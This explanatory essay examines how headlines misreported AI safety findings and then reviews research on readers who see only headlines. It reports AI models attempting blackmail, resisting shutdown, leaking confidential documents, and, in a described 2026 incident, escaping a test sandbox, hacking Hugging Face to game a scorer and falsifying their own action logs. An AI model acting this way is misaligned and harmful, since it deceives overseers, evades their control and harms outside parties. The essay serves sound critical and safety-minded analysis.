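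The researchers think Claude treated the blackmail prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story would. Science fiction matters to their explanation only because Claude "most likely" learned from it what to expect of an AI. One experiment, which used a scenario about sabotaging research, fits this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing someone else.

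Kutasov and colleagues also had a model write new stories in which an AI behaves well. A model trained on them misbehaved less. This is good evidence that such stories help, but it doesn't establish that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail. The new stories might work just as well if the model had learned to blackmail from spy novels or from news reports about real blackmailers. To test the cause, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with stories about hostile AI and one without, and compare how they behaved.

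Research papers could be another source. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes adopted the role of a deceptive AI from a published experiment, and Anthropic thought the model had probably learned this from transcripts of that research.

The stronger claim seems to have come from Anthropic's own publicity. GB News and Ars Technica quote the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That wording isn't in the technical report and probably comes from the social media thread that accompanied it. As with the university press releases that Sumner and colleagues studied, some of the exaggeration was there before reporters started writing. Headline writers then narrowed "internet text" to science fiction. The technical report does mention science fiction, but with the qualifier "most likely", which none of these headlines kept.

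The coverage also obscured what researchers learned about how to reduce the misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues took the obvious approach of training the model on examples in which it refuses to misbehave in situations much like the test. This reduced misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent, averaged over three scenarios. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas of their own, worked at least as well. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

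The Next Web wrongly described the remedy as stories in which fictional AI characters face "the same kinds of cornering scenarios" and choose better. The stories weren't about blackmail, and the result was interesting because training on unrelated material had carried over to the test. Training on similar scenarios, which Anthropic had used for Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked less well. That model almost never attempted blackmail in the test but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models.

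Good test results are easy to exaggerate too, and a headline like "Claude cured of blackmail" would be as misleading as some of those from 2025. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the public version of the report, states that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has attempted blackmail in this evaluation, compared with "up to 96%" for Opus 4. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had eliminated the behavior. Kutasov and colleagues are more careful, writing that a score of zero reflects their current tests and doesn't guarantee safety in every situation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other kinds of alignment failure in newer models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

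### The model that would not shut down

Many headlines in May 2025 also reported that OpenAI's o3 model had refused to shut down. In tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangers from AI, the model had rewritten a script so that it could keep running. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* (Edwards, 2025) reports that o3 did this in 7 percent of runs when explicitly told to allow the shutdown, and in 79 percent when it was not. Other researchers later argued that conflicting instructions explain much of the result, since the model also had a task to finish. The word "refused" implies that the model understood the order and put its own survival first, which the tests did not establish.

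### The dispute over contrived tests

Edwards, who makes the critics' case at length, says the headlines present "design flaws dressed up as intentional guile". He points out that nobody says a robotic lawnmower decided to hurt someone when it fails to detect their foot and runs over it. He also argues that models have learned from decades of stories about rebellious machines, so a model given the beginning of such a story tends to supply the familiar ending. He made this argument nine months before Anthropic's report on the subject.

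He also quotes Joseph Howley, a classicist at Columbia University, who complained that Anthropic had got the "breathless coverage" it wanted for systems that were "responding exactly as prompted". There is some evidence that the company wanted attention. Willison (2026) quotes a member of its alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to be able to describe results to policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people". The researchers chose an extramarital affair for that reason, so it is not surprising that headline writers focused on it.

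But a vivid result can still be sound, and "exactly as prompted" is an overstatement, because Anthropic never told any model to blackmail anyone. In the version with the lower rate, Anthropic had told Claude not to use personal affairs as leverage, and Claude still did so in 37 percent of the runs.

In an article meant to correct the coverage, Edwards wrongly claims that the researchers told Claude it had already tried ethical approaches and failed. The system card contains nothing like this. In the June study, the emails implied that Kyle's colleagues, not the model, had tried and failed. Edwards's version makes blackmail look like a last resort after the model had tried everything else.

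Headline writers and reporters who described the models as acting deliberately were also repeating Anthropic. The company wrote in its June study that the models "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions" and had calculated that harm was the best way to reach their goals. Its evidence was the reasoning the models wrote down before acting. Grok 3 Beta, for example, called using Kyle's affair "risky and unethical" and then recommended it as possibly the most effective option. Anthropic warned on the same page that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its decision.

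In the experiments, the models attempted blackmail when they faced a threat or a conflict over goals, and never when the researchers removed both. The lawnmower comparison misses this, because a lawnmower with a faulty sensor will run over a foot regardless of any goal. A model that takes harmful steps when they serve its goal doesn't need feelings or a will to live, but it is dangerous in a different way from a machine that malfunctions. Edwards would probably agree about the danger, since he considers such tests valuable and fears that companies will give unreliable systems important jobs.

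Defenders of the tests can also point out that the behavior wasn't limited to Claude. Although the researchers had tuned the prompts on Anthropic's models, several models from other companies attempted blackmail just as readily. In another scenario, the company assured the models that it would not replace them, but its plans conflicted with their assigned goal. All 16 models leaked confidential documents to a supposed competitor, at rates ranging from 4 to 100 percent. An article in Lawfare cites such findings as support for old warnings that capable AI systems will by default use any strategy that might succeed, including criminal ones. The evidence doesn't support a claim that broad, because the models generally preferred ethical methods when any were available.

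The scenario may also have made blackmail unusually likely. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison quotes the researchers' suggestion that they may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named for the dramatic rule that a gun shown in the first act has to go off later. The emails contained little besides the shutdown and the affair, so a model that has learned how stories work would tend to use both. Real inboxes are full of irrelevant messages, so a test of whether the result holds in more realistic conditions would have to hide the affair among thousands of them.

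One critic who found the original scenario absurd tried to write a more ordinary version. In it, employees discuss switching one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to a rival company's model, and behave more professionally than the characters in Anthropic's version. In 30 runs of three such scenarios, Claude attempted blackmail only once. It accepted the change without resistance in only about half of the runs, and in others it leaked the affair to colleagues or invented technical problems with the new model. The critic, who had expected better behavior, found this more alarming than Anthropic's results.

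Most of the misbehavior depended on one sentence instructing the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When the critic removed that sentence from one of the new scenarios, Claude cooperated in all ten runs, but removing it from the original scenario did not stop the blackmail. These experiments were too small and informal for "half" to be treated as a measured rate. They suggest, however, that some forms of resistance were easier to produce than the system card's phrase "extreme situations" implies.

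Playing down such a result can therefore mislead people too. In June 2025 Anthropic knew of no case like this in real use, but AI agents have since misbehaved outside the limits of their tests, most famously in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The system card also warned customers to be careful with instructions such as "take initiative", because in scenarios involving serious wrongdoing they had led Claude to lock users out of systems and to email the press and the police. A business owner who had read only that Claude misbehaves in far-fetched fiction would have little reason to be careful with that instruction.

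## The Hugging Face break-in and the extinction forecasts of 2026

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The blackmail tests could not have harmed anyone, because the company and its engineer were fictional, but Hugging Face is a real company, so headlines had no fictional setting to leave out. Many headlines used the word "rogue" at a time when little was known about what the agents had been trying to do.

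### "OpenAI says its AI model went rogue"

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. According to the security company Bitdefender, Hugging Face described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Willison notes that Hugging Face did not yet know which language model the system used.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its own models had carried out the attack. The headline, the mildest of the affair, omitted this: "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation".

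In the text of its statement, OpenAI said it had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off some of the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking, and it relied on an isolated test environment to keep them off the internet. The models found a way out and then, according to the statement, broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and the models "hyperfocused" on the test, but never called them rogue.

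Reporters chose the word "rogue", but not all of them attributed the claim to OpenAI in their headlines. *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026), in *Fortune*, attributes it to no one. The German broadcaster DW published *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), and Scientific American published *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. Reuters' *OpenAI models 'go rogue'* (2026) begins by reporting that OpenAI "said on Tuesday" that an agent went rogue. Bitdefender wrote that OpenAI had "confirmed" it, in an article that asked whether the incident was as serious as some reports suggested.

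The DW, *Scientific American* and Reuters articles all make the same attribution in their first sentence as in their headlines, so a reader would notice the overstatement only by comparing them with OpenAI's statement. DW even quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had written of "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". DW credited three news agencies for its article, so a single agency's choice of word may have reached many newsrooms. The phrase "OpenAI admits" also makes a reporter's interpretation sound like a confession from the people who knew most about the incident.

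The word "blamed" in the Associated Press' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) gives a different impression, that the company was shifting responsibility onto its software. This is partly fair, since OpenAI's statement dwells on what the models did. But OpenAI also acknowledged that it had deliberately left its usual safeguards off and needed better monitoring.

A day before Nolan's article, *Fortune* had published *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), which doesn't use the word in its headline. The full headline runs to 27 words and names the test environment, the victim and the aim of cheating on an evaluation. Only "secretly" goes beyond OpenAI's statement. Calmly worded headlines could also be inaccurate. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentioned only one model, although OpenAI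 had described "a combination" of models. OpenAI later reported that an unreleased research model was responsible for much of the activity, so the Axios headline was closer to the truth than it seemed in July, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the test, had also taken part.

### Two meanings of "rogue"

Within days, some outlets were correcting the first headlines. Live Science published the most direct correction, *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, and promised to explain "what really happened". Whether this correction is right depends on what "rogue" means.

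In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing laboratory Apollo Research, distinguished two meanings of "rogue". The word can describe a system whose behavior goes far beyond what its developers intended, or one that has developed malicious goals of its own. Hobbhahn thought the OpenAI agents were "definitely rogue" in the first sense, and did not claim that they had malicious goals.

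In the same article, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word, saying, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Much of the disagreement is about vocabulary, since both men knew that the agents had cheated and that nobody had wanted them to attack another company. But Hobbhahn also disputed that the system had simply done what it was told. He said breaking into another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

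None of the July headlines containing "went rogue" made clear whether a test had gone badly out of bounds or a machine had turned against people. The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026), published on August 4, wrongly adopted the second meaning. It asked in its headline whether we had lost control and stated in its summary line that OpenAI technology "has a mind of its own". Nothing that OpenAI or Hugging Face had published supported that.

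The Live Science headline has the same ambiguity in reverse. The experts in the article deny that the models had an agenda. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, said the models had not decided to attack Hugging Face "while twirling their digital moustache". Yet the article reports that they kept going well beyond the boundaries their creators expected, which is what Hobbhahn means by unintended behavior. People who saw only the headline would conclude that the earlier reports were false, but the article confirms them in one common meaning of "rogue". Live Science uses the word more loosely in a story linked below the article, about 32 ways AI can "go rogue". The first example in that story's headline is a chatbot that makes up an answer.

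Buckley compared the models to a dog whose owner tells it to fetch a ball but leaves the garden gate open. If the easiest ball to find is in a park down the road, the dog will go there, and nobody would call it rogue. The comparison makes a fair point about careless owners, but a dog that had learned to pick the lock would be a closer match, because Live Science reports that the models got out by finding and exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

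In July, nobody could fully explain "what really happened." Hugging Face published a 23-page account near the end of the month, when OpenAI had added only a short list of updates to its statement. Forlini (2026) described this contrast in the headline *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. In one of the updates, OpenAI disclosed that the models had also used exposed passwords or similar credentials to get into four accounts on other services.

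### What the investigators found in August

The fullest account of the agents' behavior is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on August 26, 2026. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another, and from about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

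Most early reports had described one agent or one model. An agent is a single running copy of a model with a task and some tools, so two models can power thousands of agents at once. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents in this test from each other. METR found that about 1,200 of them had found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

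The investigators also revised the account of the motive. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal solutions. Some of the tasks were impossible because of an oversight, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones with those tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer and disqualify them for cheating. METR understands that no such check existed.

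In July, OpenAI had said that the solutions were the target, and both *Scientific American* and Live Science had repeated this. Kahn and Forlini's phrase about cheating on an evaluation is still accurate because it covers both motives. Their word "secretly" was unsupported, but it also turned out to have some basis. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7 percent of the records it examined contained successful falsifications, all of them small.

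The reassuring accounts held up less well. Below its headline, Live Science summarized the experts' view as models pursuing the goal humans had given them "in ways nobody anticipated". But OpenAI wanted to find out whether its models could exploit particular flaws, and agents with impossible tasks had a different goal, which was to get a passing score anyway. METR also quotes or paraphrases reasoning in which agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment but still joined it, which is hard to reconcile with Woodward's view that the system did what it was asked to do.

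"Nobody anticipated" was too generous to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had started leaving each other messages in May, and an internal team noticed some of this around the end of that month. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the agents in an earlier ExploitGym run. Staff investigated and advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes in the report that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Buckley and Woodward could not have known this when they spoke to reporters, which is a good reason to be wary of any headline presented as the real story a few days after an event.

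None of this shows that the agents had malicious goals. Their messages and reasoning concern the test, and OpenAI's report describes the attack as a byproduct of attempts to solve it. But some agents didn't focus only on their own tasks. They took part in experiments that risked failing those tasks in order to gather information for the others. The group was still trying to get passing scores, but no one had told these agents to work as a group.

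METR's evidence has limits too. The investigators relied on AI agents that they call "often-unreliable" for much of the reading, and their data lacked a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

The agents did go rogue in the sense of unintended behavior, and more thoroughly than the alarmed headlines of July had suggested, but there is no good evidence that they had malicious goals. The blogger Dubach wrote in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that 17,600 recorded actions "do not make a rogue AI". He is right that the number alone doesn't prove the agents went rogue, but it doesn't rule it out either, because the answer depends on what they were doing and whether anyone had allowed it.

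### More than 10 percent, within ten years

In September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) applied the word "rogue" to systems that do not exist yet. It reported that Anthropic researchers feared "rogue versions of superintelligent AI", meaning AI far more capable than people. Readers who had followed the July story might well have connected the two, but agents that cheat on a test are at most weak evidence about what a superintelligent system would do.

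The September coverage began on Tuesday the 8th, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. In his first post, which the Turkish outlet Harici reproduces, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor his previous employer, OpenAI, was acting responsibly. He added in a later post that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could happen in the next few years.

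These are three different claims.

| Researcher | Claim | Chance | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | The people building AI believe it could kill everyone | None given | End of the decade |
| Hubinger | AI will kill all humans | More than 10% | Within the next decade, so by September 2036 |
| Marks | AI could cause extinction or something similarly bad | None given | "The next few years" |

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes all three accurately but opens by saying that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which fits Coxon's forecast but not Hubinger's. A reader could easily apply that deadline to Hubinger's number and conclude that he expected a more than one in ten chance of extinction by about 2030. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) gives Hubinger's deadline as "within the decade" below the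 headline and "within the next decade" in the first paragraph.

Most headlines about the number were reasonably faithful. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) and FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* both gave the ten-year period in the rest of the headline. The local news site SFist also kept the period in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), but changed "more than 10%" to "10%". Hubinger had given a lower limit, so his actual estimate might be 11 percent or 40 percent. SFist's summary also added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in the sentence where he gave the number.

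The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left out the forecast's ten-year time frame. So did a Sky News headline on the website of the radio station Gaydio, although the article gave it in its first sentence. The omission changes the claim, because a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years is much more alarming than a 10 percent chance at some point in the next thousand years.

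Headlines with the wording "more than 10% chance AI could kill all humans" literally report a chance that this is possible, which is a weaker claim than Hubinger made. He wrote that AI could kill all humans, and then how likely he thought it was to do so. Few readers will have taken the headlines literally, and FOX 11 avoided the problem by dropping "could".

A few headlines got basic facts wrong. *Shut It Down*, from South Africa's Briefly, attributed the estimate to a "former Anthropic employee" in its headline, and the article repeated the mistake about Hubinger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, correctly described him and Marks as current employees. This matters because a warning from someone who still runs a company's safety research is harder to dismiss as a grievance. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill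 Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* went much further, presenting a forecast as a threat, although Hubinger was describing an outcome he wants to prevent.

### What happened to the reasons

None of these headlines gave Hubinger's reasons. According to the Sky News article, he considered the risk from present models low. He worried that AI would help build successively smarter versions of itself until it reached superintelligence, and he thought this was happening faster than expected. A reader who sees only "10% chance" could reasonably assume he meant the chatbot on their phone.

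The articles did better, but they had little detail to pass on. GDN Online pointed out that Hubinger did not explain how AI systems might wipe people out, and Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026), a media column, complains in its summary line that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". The researchers are partly to blame for that, because they announced a belief about the end of humanity in a few sentences on social media.

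Axios also tried to put the warnings in proportion, but played them down too much. It assured readers that nobody was warning of an "imminent high-level threat", a few paragraphs after quoting Marks on extinction within the next few years. Whether a few years counts as imminent is arguable, but the reassurance is clearly weaker than Marks's statement.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, because researchers who see the dangers carry on, believing a rival would otherwise get there first. He did not call the work fake. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* adds that he didn't think Anthropic was currently cutting corners on safety. His most famous phrase, the headline quotation about gambling, is accurate, but it suggests recklessness by individual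 companies, when he was mostly describing a race that none of them felt able to leave. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) has no quotation in its headline and loses little without one.

Even The Next Web, which handled Coxon's argument more carefully than most outlets, overstated Hubinger's. Hubinger had written that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan" to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. The Next Web wrote that Anthropic has no plan and is not on a path to finding one. Dropping "yet" and "clearly" turns doubt about the company's progress into a claim that it has made none.

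### Is the alarm marketing?

Some critics think frightening statements from AI companies are a form of advertising, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful, and powerful products attract investors and customers. They argue that critics who repeat the companies' darkest claims help to sell the technology, a pattern known as "criti-hype". Axios reports a related charge that Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors.

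The charge also came up after the break-in. Live Science observed that OpenAI, in its account, warned of the dangers of capable models while showing how capable its own newest models were. Buckley recommended separating "the technical evidence from the marketing narrative", and added that a commercial motive does not make the findings untrue. Outside investigators later examined the evidence and described a larger incident than OpenAI had announced in July. A publicity stunt would also be an odd explanation, since another company had already detected the attack and made it public.

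Forecasts are harder to check. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the September messaging could be "PR and marketing" by companies preparing to sell shares to the public. In the same interview, which PinkNews quotes, she pleaded with investors not to put money into Anthropic if those were its values. The posts would be ineffective as marketing if investors reacted that way.

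Coxon anticipated the accusation and wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt". He claimed that executives choose milder words for the press and express more fear in private, which is the opposite of what the critics suspect. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he also left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This is strong evidence that he meant what he wrote. It does not apply to Hubinger and Marks, who still work at Anthropic, although Axios reporters who talked with dozens of people inside the AI companies over several months found them increasingly frightened.

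The companies' staff have also asked for measures that would cost their employers money. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Some executives may want a slower race because it suits whoever is ahead, but that motive is unlikely to explain more than a thousand signatures.

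People outside the companies have made similar forecasts. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, has put the odds of a catastrophe caused by AI at 10 to 20 percent. Fortune (2023) reported that Paul Christiano, who had by then left OpenAI, gave the same range for an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. Neither man had a product to promote at the time, but both had worked at the companies they were warning about, so they are not a fully independent check. Their forecasts also differ from Hubinger's, because a catastrophe need not kill everyone and neither range came with his ten-year limit.

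The Next Web notes that many other serious researchers put the figure far lower, some at effectively zero because they don't think AI is heading toward the jump in ability that the forecasts assume. It also makes a point that most headlines left out, that Hubinger gave a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that a probability for something that has never happened is not a measurement. The marketing charge does not help decide between these views, because a researcher can sincerely believe a forecast that is good for business, and a forecast can be wrong even if nobody profits from it.

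Coxon's resignation post drew more than 100 million views within days, while a very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg suggests that public anger about data centers had made people more willing to listen. He also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who describe how a claim can seem more plausible simply because people keep encountering it, whether or not it is true.

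## What readers learn from a headline alone

People who saw only the headline, and perhaps a line of summary, learned the number in Evan Hubinger's forecast but not his reasons for it. Psychologists and communication researchers have tested what such readers miss, and whether reading the article corrects the impression left by a misleading headline. Almost all of this research concerns health, crime and politics, so applying it to AI takes some guesswork.

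### Sharing without clicking

People did not click on about 75 percent of the links they forwarded on Facebook between 2017 and 2020. Sundar, Snyder and colleagues (2024) found this by analyzing more than 35 million public posts with links for *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*. According to Penn State, Sundar's university, the data came from Facebook's parent company, Meta, and covered links that US users had shared more than 100 times.

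The 75 percent figure describes people who share links, and most people who see a link don't share it, so the figure doesn't show how many people read only the headline. Suppose 1,000 people see a link to an article about a chatbot that attempts blackmail. Sixty click on it and 20 share it, 15 of those without clicking. The rate of sharing without clicking is 75 percent, but 940 people never opened the article, and some of them scrolled past without reading even the headline. If 300 people had clicked instead of 60, the rate could still have been 75 percent.

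Some people who shared without clicking may also have known what the article said. Snyder told NJIT, in *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles*, that people may study some posts by other means before sharing them. They might have read the same story on the newspaper's own website. Dolan (2024) notes in *Study finds 75% of Facebook shares are made without reading the content* that Meta supplied only totals for groups of users, so the researchers could not follow any individual.

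The rate of sharing without clicking was higher for political content, especially when a link suited the sharer's own politics. A story about a chatbot's behavior in a safety test has no obvious political side, so the rate for such stories may be lower. The data also end in 2020 and cover only one platform.

Other figures for headline-only reading are no better supported. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines*, a paper on training people to detect clickbait, states that only 40 percent of news readers read past the headline, but it took that figure from an earlier source instead of measuring it.

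People who share AI news stories without clicking on them still spread the headlines to more readers. Sundar points out that these readers may assume the person who shared the link has already checked it.

### One article under two headlines

Editors can defend a misleading headline by saying that the article supplies the details. *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) tested this defence by changing the headlines while keeping the articles the same. In the first of two experiments, 51 students at the University of Western Australia each read four articles and then took a surprise quiz.

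Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes an experiment in which students read an article reporting that burglaries had risen 0.2 percent in the past year but fallen 10 percent over the decade. Some students saw the headline "Downward trend in burglary rate", and the others saw "Number of burglaries going up". Both headlines were true, but the article made clear that the long decline was the main point. A second article, about deaths in natural disasters, had the same structure. Students who saw the fair headlines answered 58 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 46 percent for those who saw the misleading ones.

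The students' conclusions were sounder than their memories. Whichever headline they had seen, they expected burglaries to fall the next year. This detail comes from Maria Konnikova's *New Yorker* article on the experiments, which 5election (2015) reposted as *How Headlines Change the Way We Think?*

The other two articles contrasted the views of experts with those of people with much weaker credentials, and the results were reversed. One was about genetically modified food. Big Think quotes the text, in which more than a dozen science academies found no evidence of harm and a spokeswoman for an invented organic food group said the long-term effects were unknown. The headline was either "GM foods are safe" or "GM foods may pose long-term health risks". The headline did not affect what students remembered, but those who read the second one predicted far higher future health costs than the evidence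 in the article warranted.

Konnikova's explanation is that readers notice a blatant mismatch and correct for it but miss a subtle one. That may be right, but the experiment had only two articles of each kind, and the kinds also differed in other ways. The burglary article gave students two numbers and made clear which mattered. With the food article, students had to decide whom to believe, so they may have used the headline as a hint.

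Like the food article, AI coverage often quotes sources who disagree. When reporters asked whether OpenAI's agents had gone rogue, Marius Hobbhahn and Alan Woodward, who both had relevant expertise, gave opposite answers. If the Australian result holds for such stories, readers of an article that quotes both men could reach different conclusions depending on whether its headline uses "rogue" or "didn't go 'rogue'".

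### The headline alone or with the article

People who read a short post about a scientific finding learn much less than people who read an article about it. In *KnowledgeGain* (2026), participants answered the same comprehension questions before and after reading an article from the website ScienceAlert, the abstract of the original paper, or a promotional post or thread on X. Afterwards, article readers averaged 80 out of 100, abstract readers 75 and post readers 49. A post is usually longer than a headline, so people who read only a headline would probably have scored even lower. The article also took longer to read, about 168 seconds compared with 36 for the post.

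A comparison like this can't separate the effect of reading only the headline from the effect of a bad headline. To separate them, Carcioppolo, Lun and McFarlane varied both in *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*. They randomly assigned participants to six groups, which saw an accurate headline, an exaggerated one or a question, with or without the article.

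The first study had 629 American participants and used a *Cosmopolitan* article, "White wine has a scary link to skin cancer". The research behind it had found a modest increase in skin cancer among people who drank more white wine. The researchers edited the article to summarize this research accurately, kept the original headline as the exaggerated version, and wrote the other two headlines themselves. Participants then answered three questions that tested whether they recognized facts from the article and three that tested whether they could apply them, such as to the risk of a man who drinks a glass of white wine every day.

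Reading the article raised the average recognition score by 0.73 points out of 3 after an accurate headline, 0.67 after a question, and only 0.01 after the exaggerated headline. It improved people's ability to apply the facts about equally after all three headlines, and those who had read it did about as well on this measure whichever headline they had seen. Carcioppolo and colleagues concluded that an exaggerated headline leaves an impression that "even corrective information in the text cannot change", but the second measure doesn't support such a strong statement.

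The second study was larger, with 1,674 participants, and used three articles on different subjects. The researchers registered their plan before collecting the data. Two of the exaggerated headlines left out conditions, as AI headlines often do. "Pollution wipes out benefits of exercise, study suggests" omitted that the finding concerned people over 60, which the accurate version included. "For the first time, researchers eliminated HIV from the genomes of living animals" omitted that the animals were mice and that the treatment worked in only 30 percent of them.

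The table shows average comprehension scores, again out of 3. Some are calculated from the differences between groups that the paper reports, so they are accurate only to within a few hundredths.

| Headline | Headline only | With the full article | Gain from the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.63 | 1.83 | 0.20 |
| Question | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.66 |
| Exaggerated | 1.02 | 1.66 | 0.64 |

The damage from an exaggerated headline depended on whether people went on to read the article, a pattern statisticians call an interaction. Among headline-only readers, the accurate headline had an advantage of about 0.61 points over the exaggerated one. Among people who also got the article, the advantage shrank to 0.17. The article therefore made up for nearly three quarters of the damage.

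People who saw only the accurate headline understood almost as much as people who read the whole article under the exaggerated one. This is the most useful result for editors, since a good headline also reaches people who never click. But the result partly reflects the choice of questions. One of the three articles was about taste and personality, and participants had to judge whether David, who enjoys bitter flavors, was more likely to show antisocial traits than his brother Charles, who prefers sweets. The accurate headline nearly answers that question, because it reports that a taste for bitter things predicted psychopathy, narcissism and similar traits. It would not have helped participants answer a question about how the study measured people's tastes.

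The low scores also don't prove that headline-only readers believed something false. Participants could answer "I do not know", which counted as wrong. People who saw only question headlines, which made no claim, scored as low as those who saw only exaggerated ones. Some of the difference between accurate and exaggerated headlines may therefore come from missing information rather than a false impression. This distinction matters for AI news because a reader who is sure the blackmailed engineer was real has less reason to check than one who doesn't know.

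The damage that remained after people had read the article is small and rather uncertain. The difference of 0.17 points is about a sixth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary between people. If the headline had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about four times in a hundred, just under the usual limit of five. The study is worth repeating before anyone relies on that number.

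Neither study found that the type of headline changed how much personal risk people felt, but the questions may have been too narrow to detect a difference. For one question, people had to agree or disagree that they were at risk of skin cancer "because I drink a lot of white wine", and someone who rarely drinks wine would disagree after any headline. In the first study, people who read only the headline felt slightly more overwhelmed by the amount of cancer information than people who read the article, whether the headline was accurate or exaggerated.

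### Judging whether a story is true

Having the full text of an article helps readers understand it, and also helps them slightly in deciding whether to believe it. In *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge popular articles within 48 hours of publication, when most readers would come across them. Each day they took the most popular new article from each of five groups of websites, ranging from mainstream outlets to unreliable ones. Six professional fact-checkers rated each article, and their most common verdict counted as correct.

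Some participants got only the headline and the lead, the opening lines that summarize a story, while others got the full article. The researchers also hid the name of the source from some people in each group. The full article made people only 8.9 percentage points more likely to agree with the fact-checkers when the source was hidden, and only 5.9 points more likely when it was visible.

Reading past the headline might help more with articles about AI safety tests. A false story rarely contains the facts that refute it, so Aslett's readers had to rely on hints such as bad grammar or a lack of outside experts, whereas the BBC's blackmail article said that the company was fictional. The comparison is limited, though, because the BBC story was not false. Its readers had to work out what kind of event it described, and nobody has tested how well people do that from a headline and lead.

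Knowing the source helps readers less with AI headlines than it did in this experiment, where the name of an unreliable website made people 6 or 7 points less likely to believe an article. The BBC, *Fortune* and Axios were among the outlets whose headlines left out that the blackmail was part of a test, and none of those names would make a reader suspicious.

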